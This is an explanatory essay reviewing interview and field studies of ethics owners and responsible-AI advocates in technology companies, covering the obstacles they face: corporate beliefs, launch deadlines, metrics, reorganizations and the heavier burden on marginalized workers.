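# Ethics Owners and Ethics Entrepreneurs in Technology Companies: What Interview and Field Studies Found

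## Who ethics owners are and how researchers have studied them

An ethics owner is an employee responsible for coordinating ethics work across a technology company, whatever their job title. Large companies began creating these posts in the late 2010s. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) named the people who hold them "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics*. One ethics owner works at a global firm in Silicon Valley that sells software platforms to other companies. She has ethics in her job title and decades of experience in engineering and management. She might give a talk on ethical design at an industry conference, run a closed workshop where fellow ethics owners write ideas on sticky notes, draft an academic paper, or review one of her company's products. She promotes ethics so persistently on internal channels that colleagues think of her as an evangelist.

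She described much of this work as translation, such as turning the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic corporate customers. She also looks for ways to reconcile metrics that drive revenue, such as clicks, with a sounder idea of what a platform gives its users. Metcalf and colleagues found it remarkable that a profit-seeking firm would pay someone to spend so much of her time criticizing its industry.

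### What it means to own ethics

In corporate speech, owning a project means being responsible for it, often across several divisions. The owner shares accountability for the project and makes sure that other parts of the company take it up. Ethics owners have varied job titles. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an account of a talk by Moss and Metcalf at the university's institute for human-centered AI, lists a responsible AI lead, a civil liberties lead and heads of policy, product and legal teams among the interviewees. ("Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on the fairness, transparency, accountability and harms of AI products.) In a follow-up report, *Ethics Owners* (2020), Moss and Metcalf summed up the job as "translating public pressure into new corporate practices".

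The pressure came from a series of scandals. Metcalf and colleagues cite the role of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, in the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit referendum. They also cite racial bias in facial recognition and in the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will flee before trial, and tools that companies developed for the battlefield and for repressive immigration enforcement. Journalists, academics and the companies' own employees exposed these cases. Nearly all the interviewees named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. This is their interpretation, and a board might have given other reasons, but company filings show that executives had begun to see a financial risk. Alphabet, Google's parent, warned investors in its annual report for 2018 that AI products could raise ethical problems and hurt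 revenue.

People who owned legal affairs or security in these companies could draw on established practices and accepted ways of judging their work. Ethics owners had neither, and they had few outside rules to follow. Their place in the company was also uncertain, because their work bordered on many existing functions, such as legal, safety, content moderation, policy, research, and product design. The people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed did not agree on whether an ethics owner should report to an inward-facing chief technology officer or to an outward-facing chief executive or chief counsel. One interviewee defined ethics as whatever lay outside regulation, and said the absence of regulation made the work logistically easier. In practice, ethics owners looked for things the company could do but was not yet doing. This gave them some freedom, but the company's existing structure limited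 it by determining where those gaps were.

### Owners and entrepreneurs

Four years later, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) proposed a second term, "ethics entrepreneur", for an ethics worker who lacks formal authority and tries to establish new practices through persuasion and alliances. Before presenting his results, an interviewee they call Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out whether anyone on the product team was particularly influential. He, the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team then worked out who needed to attend. Ethics workers in the study generally could not order a change to a product before its launch, so this kind of preparation was a large part of their job.

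"Ethics owner" describes an assignment, and "ethics entrepreneur" describes how people work when the assignment comes without power. The same person can be both, and someone can also be an entrepreneur with no assignment. In *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 people who called themselves advocates for responsible AI and found that only eight had the work in their job descriptions. Six more trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised concerns as they came up in their ordinary work.

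Researchers also used the two terms to study different questions. Metcalf and colleagues asked what happens to ethics once it becomes someone's job, and they feared that the industry's faith in merit, technology and markets would absorb it. Ali and colleagues took the obstacles as given and asked how people get ethics work done despite them. They wrote that their framing offers some hope of change from within, but they warned against relying on individuals to bring it about.

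### Decoupling and the people who work against it

The idea of the ethics entrepreneur builds on an older one from the sociology of organizations, which Ali and colleagues take from John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate, while daily work carries on much as before. Sociologists call this gap between formal structure and daily work decoupling, and they distinguish two forms of it.

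Both gaps can occur in a school. If a principal introduces a policy to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom, teachers may go on teaching as they always have. The gap is then between policy and practice. If the teachers do follow the policy but the school plays down its measures of achievement, nobody can tell whether the pupils learn more, and the gap is between means and ends. A technology company would have the first gap if it published a principle of fairness but its product teams never checked whether a model makes more errors for one group than for another. It would have the second if its teams ran every such check, filed the results, and launched the product they would have launched anyway.

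The gap between means and ends is the harder one to see, and there are reasons to expect it in AI ethics. Ali and colleagues cite the organizational scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who argued in 2012 that demands for transparency have made it embarrassing for organizations to ignore their own policies, so they tend to carry them out whether or not the policies achieve much. Bromley and Powell thought this gap was most likely where results are hard to measure and where insiders champion a cause that came from outside. Both conditions hold for fairness in machine learning.

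Unlike ethics washing, which means inventing or exaggerating a commitment to ethics to protect a reputation, decoupling does not require an intention to mislead. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) note in *Minimum Viable Ethics* that in a large company with separate divisions and poor records of results, the people inside may themselves believe that the organization has changed. An ethics worker can report in an interview that a product team skipped a review, but may have no way of knowing whether the reviews that did take place spared users any harm.

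Individuals may bring about change when formal structures do not. In 1988, the sociologist Paul DiMaggio described institutional entrepreneurs as organized actors who see a new institution as a chance to realize interests they value highly. Such people must first break with the accepted way of doing things and then make their alternative routine. Part of their work is naming a failing in the organization and justifying a particular remedy, which other scholars call theorization. Ahlawat and colleagues give an example from computer security, where practitioners built tools for testing code, hoping engineers would adopt them if they were easy to use. When such efforts succeed, policy, practice and outcome align again, which Ali and colleagues call recoupling.

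The concept fits ethics workers imperfectly. DiMaggio's definition requires "sufficient resources", but Ali and colleagues found that the people they interviewed were short of authority, staff and time. These workers did have personal relationships, a few allies in middle management and diplomatic skill. Whether those resources are sufficient is an empirical question, so it matters how researchers gathered their evidence.

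### Three studies and their methods

A third study came between those of ethics owners and ethics entrepreneurs. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) asked practitioners which company structures helped or hindered responsible AI, what they wanted to see in the future, and what it would take to get there.

| Study | Interviews | Other material | People and companies |
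|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Ethnographic fieldwork and texts | Companies with over 1,000 employees and headquarters or sizeable offices in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, begun in late 2019 | A workshop of 13 groups | 19 organizations; 21 interviewees in the United States |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, four of them with machine-learning workers outside responsible AI | About 40 hours of observation in 2022 | Employees, academics and consultants; companies from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands |

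Of these studies, *Owning Ethics* comes closest to ethnography, which usually means spending long periods among the people one studies and watching what they do, as well as asking them about it. The paper draws on fieldwork from before and during the project and reports things the researchers witnessed. For instance, at nearly every meeting of ethics owners they attended, someone raised the difficulty of getting a measure of ethics into annual staff reviews. But the paper gives no count of hours and no list of sites, and the scenes it describes come from gatherings of ethics owners and industry events. A reader cannot tell how much of the argument rests on observation and how much on the 17 interviews.

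Ali and colleagues spent 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. This was a sensible way to learn how people in the field discuss their work publicly, and it helped the researchers decide whom to approach. But it shows little of what happens inside companies, such as when an ethics worker asks a product manager for two more weeks. For that, the study relies on video interviews of 30 to 70 minutes, all of which the lead author conducted. The researchers noticed that their interviewees, 24 of whom had graduate degrees, tended to shift from describing their own experience to analyzing the field in general, and they kept track of which the interviewees were doing.

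Rakova and colleagues called their method "ethnographic interviews" in the abstract dated June 22, 2020. By March 2021, they had revised this to the more accurate "semi-structured qualitative interviews", which follow a prepared guide but allow the conversation to depart from it.

Interviews are common in this field. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, counted them in 106 of 161 studies. Observing people at work can reveal other things. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers shadowed governance and project meetings inside one company for about 22 hours. They set out to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but concluded during the study that resistance among the practitioners who were supposed to use them was the more pressing problem. Their access was limited to a single setting, and they advise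 care in generalizing from it.

### Who is missing

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from their company's lawyers or worries about privacy, and others gave no reason. Four who agreed to be interviewed refused to be recorded. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews.

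It is hard to know which way this skews the results. People under the tightest legal constraints are probably absent, and some of them may have had the worst experiences. Former employees can talk more freely and may have left because things went badly. People whose recommendations are accepted without opposition may see little point in answering a recruitment message. Both studies also found some interviewees by asking others for names (snowball sampling), which adds another bias because people tend to recommend colleagues who see things as they do.

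All three studies concentrate on people who do ethics work or care about it, and they report much less from the managers who turn down their recommendations. Ali and colleagues tried to fill this gap by writing to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This suggests that these teams may be isolated, but six replies from personal contacts are weak evidence.

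### The researchers' own ties to the industry

Several of the researchers had ties to the industry they studied. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* had authors from the consultancy Accenture, the music-streaming company Spotify, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had four authors, one at Google Research and three at Stanford. Metcalf co-founded Ethical Resolve, a consultancy that, according to Stanford HAI's speaker biography *Jacob Metcalf*, offers clients a range of ethics services.

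Researchers have better access when they study their own company. Duran and colleagues explain that corporate employees hesitate to discuss unreasonable colleagues or indifferent leaders, particularly with people from other companies. Of the 22 advocates they interviewed, 16 worked at the same firm as two of the researchers, knew the research group's reputation, and spoke candidly. The other six told very similar stories, which is some evidence that the findings are not peculiar to one workplace.

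Insiders have less distance from the people they study. A researcher who belongs to the same profession as the interviewees may accept their view of who is being obstructive, and someone who sells ethics services has an interest in companies continuing to buy them. In *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, Moss told Marketplace that companies should create such roles. Still, *Owning Ethics* ends by asking whether the industry can be ethical without questioning its basic beliefs, which is an awkward message for a consultant's clients.

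Safeguards can reduce the problem. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) had a first author who was also the AI governance officer of the company under study, but an outside researcher helped run the workshop and took separate notes. The company could check the manuscript only for confidential information. Another remedy is to see whether researchers without such ties find the same thing. Ahlawat and colleagues, who worked at Princeton University and at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, interviewed 26 professionals and also found a wide gap between ethics practices and changes to products. However, the researchers had adopted the idea of the ethics entrepreneur before they began, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if they had arrived at the idea on their own.

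## How beliefs about talent, technology and markets narrow ethics

*Owning Ethics* traces the job of ethics owner to outside criticism of companies. A new ethics owner has to produce something colleagues can use, which means working through the existing managers, reviews and launch approvals. Metcalf and colleagues argue that these structures determine which ethical questions people in the company can ask. One interviewee described an internal debate about whether a prospective client's project suited his organization's goals. He said the debate was about "the mechanics and politics" and never really about ethics.

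The researchers drew on a branch of anthropology called ordinary ethics, which studies the morals in what people do every day without much thought. The anthropologist Jarrett Zigon added the idea of a moral breakdown, a moment when people cannot go on as usual and have to ask how they ought to live. Nobody can stay in that state for long, so people return to routine, though in Zigon's account never to quite the same one. Cambridge Analytica was such a breakdown for the technology industry, and an ethics owner's task is to help colleagues reach a better routine than the one they left. Metcalf and colleagues fear that companies will return to routine too soon, having added some procedures without changing their priorities.

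Investors press technology companies to grow very fast, and many interviewees said that companies became huge before their management matured. By then, people discussed ethics mainly as a way to avoid losses. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

*Too Big a Word* (2020), a later essay by two of the three researchers for their employer, the research institute Data & Society, separates four meanings of "ethics". Moral justice covers questions such as whether a gig-work business is defensible if its workers have no sick leave in a pandemic. Corporate values bear on choices such as whether Google should accept a military contract that helps to automate warfare. Legal risk concerns lawsuits and regulators, and compliance is the daily work of documenting, testing and reviewing products. Critics and the public care most about moral justice, which a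 company's own staff are least equipped to deal with.

Metcalf and colleagues use three corporate logics to explain why some proposals seem sensible to insiders and others naive, which company structure does not fully explain. Corporate logics are shared beliefs about how things should work that shape and justify what a company does. Roughly, people in the industry believe that technology can solve social problems, that the most talented people will invent the solutions, and that a free market will reward the best solutions.

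### Meritocracy

Meritocracy is the belief that success reflects ability. People in Silicon Valley who hold this belief often also assume that good engineers will be good at other things, including ethics. Interviewees spoke of hiring "the best people" from "top schools" and rewarding them richly. One engineer said, "The tech industry claims to be a meritocracy. It is not," but few others questioned the idea so directly.

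The belief affects who gets to judge a product. Some interviewees described engineers as best placed to judge whether an imagined harm was technically possible, which also let engineers dismiss it. Legislators who stumbled over technical details were easy to ignore. Speakers at ethics events in Silicon Valley routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away. Codes of ethics and training courses also rely on individual engineers' good judgment, so a company can blame an individual when something goes wrong.

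Metcalf and colleagues do not doubt that these people mean well, but they object that engineers have a limited perspective. Moss told Marketplace that companies often gather staff in a room to think hard about what could go wrong, but that these staff struggle to imagine harm to someone whose life is unlike theirs. Fancy (2021), in *The Ethics Owners*, a summary of Moss and Metcalf's later report, connects this to the lack of racial, geographic, class and gender diversity in technical teams.

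A director at a large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, showed similar confidence. He bristled when they asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team. He said that each team had its own standards and that such problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Yet academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Some ethics owners were working against this attitude. One, at a social-media platform, said his job was to counter the assumption that product teams know best, and that his team spent far more time asking outside researchers questions than pitching them ideas.

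### Technological solutionism

Technological solutionism is the belief that any problem, including one technology has caused, has a technical solution. A senior management consultant told Metcalf and colleagues that an AI system would have no issues if its makers curated the data, checked it for fairness, reduced bias and kept records. Other interviewees conceded there was no "silver bullet" but still hoped for toolkits and checklists.

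Ethics owners have a practical reason to go along with this, because engineers know how to use software that measures bias, and offering it is a way to get them involved. Best practices have also served software well by keeping code legible and easy to repair. But they direct attention to how engineers work and away from the places where people live with the product. In his talk at Stanford HAI, Moss said that many of the most intractable social effects come from products that work exactly as intended. Tools that look for errors will not detect those effects.

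Tools can also give false reassurance about the problems they were built to find. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. Metcalf and colleagues had predicted something similar four years earlier, although Deng and colleagues attribute the practitioners' behavior to a lack of training.

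Ethics workers can consider solutions other than technical fixes. Several whom Ali and colleagues interviewed gave examples of problems where the answer was to leave AI out of the feature. The researchers do not report whether any company took that advice.

### Market fundamentalism

Metcalf and colleagues define "market fundamentalism" as the belief that markets identify the best products and set the limits of what a company can reasonably do. In practice, it means that ethics must not hurt the bottom line. A senior leader in a research division said colleagues had to feel that an ethics process added value, because they were not obliged to follow it and would skip it if they saw it as a roadblock. An executive said a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it plays by rules "that kind of don't even exist." A former social-media executive put the responsibility on consumers, saying companies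 would respond if people left services with harmful designs.

Interviewees also used this reasoning to excuse smaller companies, which they thought could not afford to work on ethics until larger ones had paid to develop the tools. As a result, ethics owners often rule out their own more ambitious proposals in advance. According to an article on ethics owners excerpted on the research site MediaWell, this also affects people's sense of success: moral victories can look like punishment, while questionable products earn big bonuses.

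Some ethics owners wanted regulation to change what the market rewards. Later studies suggest that customers can also change it. In two studies from 2024 and 2025 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining AI decisions won support once companies could see that customers wanted it. Practitioners often justify their work to leaders by its long-term value to the business, though many worry that such arguments produce only surface-level compliance. An ethics owner who relies on customer demand will have more success with harms that paying customers notice than with harms to anyone else.

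The three beliefs support one another. People take a company's profits as proof of its engineers' talent, and that talent as a reason to trust the technical solutions they propose. Metcalf and colleagues describe two pitfalls for companies that build their ethics procedures on these beliefs.

### Normalizing ethical mishaps

Companies often treat ethics as a business risk. Senior leaders estimate the legal, financial and reputational damage a possible harm could do to the company, and decide how much they can accept. Companies also borrow the "red team" from computer security, a group that tries to work out how someone could abuse a product. Both practices are reasonable, but Metcalf and colleagues argue that reasonable procedures can still lead to disaster.

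Metcalf and colleagues model their analysis on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan examined communications between NASA engineers and managers from before the launch. She found that they had developed risk procedures responsibly and followed them, but in doing so had come to define repeated signs of trouble as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and Metcalf and colleagues describe Challenger as "simply one moderate-risk event too many".

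Metcalf and colleagues think technology companies resemble NASA in how careful people gradually get used to warnings, but differ in the limits they recognize. NASA knew it could not tolerate losing lives, equipment or the mission. Technology companies have no equivalent list of institutions they must not damage, and an industry whose motto is "fail fast, fail often" rewards people for breaking rules. The researchers therefore see the technology industry as especially exposed to this gradual process.

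Harm from technology can also be harder to see than the destruction of Challenger, which weakens the comparison as evidence. Vaughan could work backwards from the explosion through the written record, but the harm from a biased ranking system may be spread over many people who never learn of it. Metcalf and colleagues do not follow any product through a series of accepted warnings to a harmful result, so normalization in technology companies remains a prediction.

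### Blinkered isomorphism

The other pitfall concerns how companies learn from one another. In 1983, DiMaggio and Powell used the term "institutional isomorphism" for the way organizations in the same field come to resemble each other. Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies to a pony in blinkers. The companies watch one another's public scandals and adopt measures to avoid the same fate, but they do not see the cases in which another company's staff stopped a harmful feature, because companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. As a result, the whole industry can prepare well for a repeat of the last scandal while missing everyday failings.

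Companies can, however, see and easily copy one another's announcements, such as white papers, blog posts and new ethics initiatives. One engineer admitted that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Another compared the industry to a cargo cult, in which people perform rituals in the hope of material rewards.

*Owning Ethics* is somewhat inconsistent about what companies hide. It describes them as keeping their successes private in one passage, and as publicizing successes and playing down failures in another. Both descriptions can be true if companies publish their commitments but keep quiet about particular decisions, good or bad.

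If secrecy is the problem, ethics owners need ways to exchange detailed cases. According to Stanford HAI, some were already doing so semi-secretly at informal gatherings, and Moss wanted regular meetings where employees could speak without clearing their remarks with the press office. Progress since then has been mostly within companies. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly record users' complaints and model failures in company databases, but that AI developers still lack anything like the incident reviews that safety-critical industries use to learn from accidents.

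### Six tensions in the work

In their 2020 report, Moss and Metcalf identified six tensions in ethics owners' work that they thought ethics owners could manage but not resolve.

| Tension | Example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ethics and corporate duty | A principled executive also has a duty to maximize value for shareholders, which many people regard as an ethical duty in itself. | Metcalf and colleagues |
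| Limiting harm and adding benefit | An ethics owner can more easily argue for a change that averts a loss than for one that does users good. | Stanford HAI |
| Selling to consumers and selling to businesses | A company that sells software to other companies can turn away a client with a poor human rights record. A social-media company has to think about millions of individual users. | Metcalf and colleagues |
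| Measurable and unmeasurable impact | An ethics owner who gets a product changed has no accepted number to show that the change worked. | Marketplace |
| Users and nonusers | A ride-share company knows a lot about its passengers and very little about how its cars affect people who rely on public transport. | Marketplace |
| Specific cases and general methods | A fairness toolkit designed for systems that classify people is little help in judging whether a chatbot is emotionally manipulative. | Deng and colleagues |

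The three logics make some of these tensions worse. Market fundamentalism, for instance, gives ethics owners a reason to talk about losses and leave out benefits. But some of the difficulty would remain even if everyone in Silicon Valley changed their beliefs, because other kinds of organizations face it too. A public hospital also knows more about its patients than about people who never come in, and it would also struggle to turn a judgment about one case into a general rule.

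### The dispute over checklists

Metcalf and colleagues warn that a checklist or software package may create an "illusion of completion". Once a team has ticked every box, its members may believe they have dealt with ethics and stop looking for harms the list leaves out.

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that a checklist would not necessarily fix anything by itself, but said it could alert expert reviewers, who could then discuss the product with the team in more depth. This is a good reply if the company has reviewers with the time and standing to intervene. Only a small minority of the interviewees described a formal ethics review at their company, and most said there was little or no formal process.

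Deng and colleagues' review gives some support to each side. Early studies found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists, whereas a 2024 study found data scientists and product managers rewriting the items to suit their own work. Rewriting a list takes some thought, but practitioners in several studies feared that their processes were turning into box-ticking and blamed a shortage of time and staff. Metcalf and colleagues put more of the blame on the belief that a procedure can settle an ethical question. More reviewers would help a good deal if the practitioners are right, but might only complete the list more thoroughly if the belief is the main problem.

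The critics did not oppose procedure itself. In the essay for Data & Society, two of them wrote that companies probably can't reach the goals of moral justice without internal processes that make those goals visible and hold people to them. They also warned that a sound process can produce bad results, as when a social-media company reviews its moderation decisions rigorously but still applies its rules unevenly.

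### The dispute over ethics washing

An ethics consultant admitted to Metcalf and colleagues that companies' public displays of concern can look like ethics washing. Ali and colleagues call that interpretation "overly simplistic" because ethics workers sometimes get products changed.

Ali and colleagues interviewed someone they call Kate, who rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. She tells them instead that she is there to help them make a better product, which in her experience everyone can support. Ali and colleagues see this as a way to make an unfamiliar practice legitimate. It is also an example of what Metcalf and colleagues feared, because a concern has to become a matter of product quality before anyone will act on it. Kate's approach works well for a problem such as a model that makes more mistakes for one group of users, since that model is plainly a worse product.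 It would be much less use to someone who thinks the company should not build the product.

The successes are good evidence that ethics work is more than show, although they come from ethics workers' own accounts. They do not establish why companies created the jobs. An executive might hire an ethics owner only to help the company's reputation, and that person might still improve several products. Ali and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that the workers' lack of authority may reflect a role meant to be symbolic.

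### Whether the beliefs cause the outcomes

The seventeen interviews and the fieldwork show that these ideas were common among people working on ethics in these companies, but they cannot show that the ideas caused companies to neglect ethical problems. All the companies came from the same industry and region, so there was no group with different beliefs to compare them with. Most of the interviewees were ethics owners describing how their colleagues think, and some of the quotations can be read in other ways. For example, Metcalf and colleagues treat the remark that "there are really good people" in all these companies as a sign of meritocratic thinking, but it could simply express loyalty.

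The concept of a logic adds to the difficulty. Metcalf and colleagues say that logics shape companies, but also that companies use them to justify their power after the fact, and a justification offered afterwards did not cause the decision. The executive who worried about following rules that competitors ignore may have believed in markets, or may have disliked them and still described the competition accurately. Siva's confidence in his company could explain why he never consulted the fairness team, but he also pointed out that a small team could not audit every product, which would be true whatever he believed.

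Metcalf and colleagues present their conclusions as risks and say it was too early to know whether the new roles would make companies more ethical. Later research offers stronger evidence that companies limit ethics work than that these beliefs are the reason. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, but only two involved controlled experiments.

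Comparisons between countries could help separate the effects of beliefs from those of circumstances. One study in the review, from 2022, found that Germany's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run, had helped establish ethical frameworks there. The reviewers attribute this to culture. But works councils also have legal powers, so German companies may behave differently because their employees can force them to.

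## How launches, metrics and reorganizations put individuals at risk

The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly had goodwill to work with, and nothing like the legal powers of a German works council. They described engineers and product managers as generally "agreeable", and one was pleasantly surprised by how much more people knew about the harms of AI than five years earlier. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, said everyone told her they were happy to help, but getting the same people to act on a recommendation was much harder.

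Ali and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to leaders. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would defend her team when it got in the way of a launch. Sienna, a social scientist, found it hard to persuade leaders when neither the law nor research gave a clear standard. Ayesha, a PhD student who had worked at several technology companies, conceded that her team would not have existed without some support from leaders. But the team still needed staff and time for tasks like labeling data, and the authority to insist on changes before a launch.

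Without that authority, ethics workers had to persuade people one at a time. Ayesha needed engineers' help but was not supposed to take up much of their time: "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much." Some colleagues became defensive. Others acknowledged a criticism and said they would do nothing about it, or tried to hand the problem back to the ethics worker, who might not know the model well enough to fix it. Ethics workers put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the rest, so the teams least interested in ethics could get the least scrutiny.

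### Launch deadlines

Product managers bring together the people and money for a product and decide how the team spends its time. An ethics worker who wants a new dataset, or wants annotators to relabel the old one, may have to ask the product team to pay for it from its own budget. Senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and some companies have made speed an official value, such as "move fast" at Meta and "bias for action" at Amazon. At the large technology company that Sam left for a non-profit, her colleagues were under pressure to launch rather than hostile to her.

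Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea. Many teams came to them only after training the model, when changes were expensive and sometimes no longer feasible. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought earlier contact would remove most of the resulting anger, and wondered why teams waited so long. Ali and colleagues suggest that companies keep ethics apart from their core work, as the theory of decoupling predicts. Another, simpler explanation is that a manager whose reputation depends on a launch date has good reason to put off a meeting that might delay it.

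Algorithm auditors have had similar trouble. In a 2022 survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock and two co-authors, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that were never implemented. The figure does not establish that deadlines were the reason. But in more recent studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said deadlines left them time for only superficial checks for bias. Those at startups had even less room for this work because their companies were struggling to survive and had no dedicated team.

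### North Star metrics

A North Star metric is the main number a company or team uses to judge its success, such as revenue or monthly users. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, heard early in his ethics career that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make fairness one of these metrics. None of the interviewees reported that this had happened.

Some product teams assumed any fairness work would make their model less accurate or cause them to miss a revenue target. Dave often heard this worry but had not seen his recommended changes make models worse. He and others still had to spend time calming such fears before they could discuss the fairness problem.

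James, a PhD student, faced a much higher standard of proof as an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team studied whether to make the company's AI products more responsible by adding friction, meaning features that slow activity on the platform. The team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down, though nobody had to prove that the existing product was safe. Engagement figures would show the effect of added friction, but the losses from changing nothing depended on harms that had not happened yet, and the company's data systems were little help in estimating them. James never saw evidence strong enough to convince the company.

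Most of the practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* also said they lacked metrics that measured the effect of their work. Product teams counted clicks, new users and the share of customers who left, none of which would show a harm that someone had prevented. Some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. Ali and colleagues add that ethics workers who spend time looking for a way to measure fairness have less time to improve it.

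Deng and colleagues found recent studies in which good documentation for evaluating models counted towards practitioners' performance indicators. This gives them credit for ethics work that used to go unrewarded, but the indicators measure the documentation, not whether the product treats people any better.

### Reorganizations

Many software companies use Agile development, in which teams divide work into small tasks, release products quickly and change direction often. In theory, frequent reorganizations let the company's structure keep up with these changes. James thought managers had come to treat staff like a website in an A/B test, where different users see different versions and the company keeps whichever performs better. He had three bosses during a three-month internship. He could not find out what earlier employees had learned, though knowing it might have saved him from repeating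 projects they had already tried.

The intern's case is extreme, because an intern knows few people and would have struggled to learn a company's history in three months anyway. But several other interviewees also mentioned frequent reorganizations and said product teams found them stressful too. Ethics workers have more to lose from reorganizations because so much of their influence depends on personal relationships. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, practitioners said that settling an ethical disagreement often depended on having a network of colleagues who trusted them. Those practitioners had been with their organizations for nearly five and a half years on average. An ethics worker who changes teams has to earn that trust again, without the budget or launch that a product manager can offer new colleagues.

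### A concern raised late

A composite of the interviews, with invented details and figures, shows how the three barriers can combine. A product team asks an ethics worker to look at a speech-recognition feature three weeks before launch. The team has already trained the model. She runs a fairness toolkit and finds that the model transcribes 91% of words correctly for one group of speakers and 82% for another. An engineer asks whether the threshold he has to meet is 80% or 85%.

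The model passes if she sets the threshold at 80%, but at 85% it fails and the team needs more recordings from the second group. No law or company rule specifies the threshold, and neither number limits the nine-point gap between the groups. A model that scored 99% for one group and 86% for the other would pass at either threshold, even though its gap is wider. If she refuses to name a number, the engineer has no target, but he will probably stop once he reaches any number she gives him.

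She asks the product manager for another month and money for the recordings. The manager agrees that the gap matters but suggests fixing it after the launch. The ethics worker could escalate to a vice-president, but the one who knew her work moved in the last reorganization, and the new one mainly knows that the team is about to deliver on time. She will be the person who delayed a launch over nothing if she escalates and few users complain, but if she keeps quiet and a journalist later reports the gap, colleagues will ask why she didn't push harder.

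### Workarounds and what they cost

Kate would probably present the gap to the team as a product quality problem. The team would then have to weigh it against every other defect, and a product manager might reasonably rank it below a bug that crashes the app. If the team does fix it, the company may count the fix as a quality improvement, and the ethics worker will have little to show for it.

Other ethics workers tried to make automated tools so convenient that engineers would use them without much persuasion. More teams may then run the checks, but fewer may discuss whether a feature needs AI at all. Engineers also have little incentive to raise the question. Interviewees in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* said their organizations rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not a problem needed one.

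Some of those practitioners appealed to leaders' fear of bad publicity. They asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. One took screenshots of an algorithm's worst results and sent them to influential colleagues. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch cost much less than fixing it afterwards. These arguments can quickly get money to fix a problem, but they work best for harms that would make a good news story. They make a much weaker case for fixing a steady, modest disadvantage to a group that journalists rarely write about.

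### Unpaid and solitary work

These workarounds take time, and companies often do not pay for it. Of the 26 practitioners in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 11 volunteered their time outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on their initiatives without a team. One said many of the volunteers who helped his or her team did not know how to present this work in their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers, some of whom risked their own advancement, had investigated possible bias in models it was about to deploy.

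The earlier study's sample was not random, so its figures are not estimates for the industry. But in 2025, most of the advocates in Duran and colleagues' study still did their advocacy outside their job descriptions. Of the 15 people in the earlier study who had official roles, most said they could shape those roles to suit their circumstances.

Companies usually judge employees by their contribution to the main metrics, so an engineer who spends a week investigating bias may have less to show at promotion time than a colleague who spent it improving engagement. This can discourage both ethics workers and the people who share their concerns. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which practitioners said many of their coworkers avoided responsible AI work and chose better-resourced projects.

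### Having to stop a launch

Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to a launch or after it and had to become a whistleblower. He realized "there were really no protections in place for me". He also thought companies failed to recognize the pressure on people who had to tell a team to cancel a launch but were often too junior to make that decision. Sam said that calling loudly for more caution was risky because her company's process did not provide for it, so she had to appeal to leaders.

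Several practitioners in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* also thought leaders listened to them because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but had trouble getting managers and the team to communicate. The data scientist said people were not open to scrutiny.

Metcalf and colleagues warned that ethics codes and training can make an individual easy to blame, and a fairness toolkit can do the same. In the speech-recognition example, the company could say that it had provided a toolkit and that the expert it hired to use it had approved the threshold, without having to explain why she had three weeks and no budget.

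### The heavier load on marginalized workers

Many interviewees told Ali and colleagues that people from marginalized groups were more likely to face this kind of pressure. Ayesha, a Black woman, observed that the colleagues most committed to the work were often those who had experienced discrimination, and she felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening. Some of the hostility at work reminded her of white supremacist and misogynist threads on Reddit. She felt unable to shut it down in her position and had to respond diplomatically. She attributed part of the hostility to an engineering culture that lets people tear others down instead of offering thoughtful criticism.

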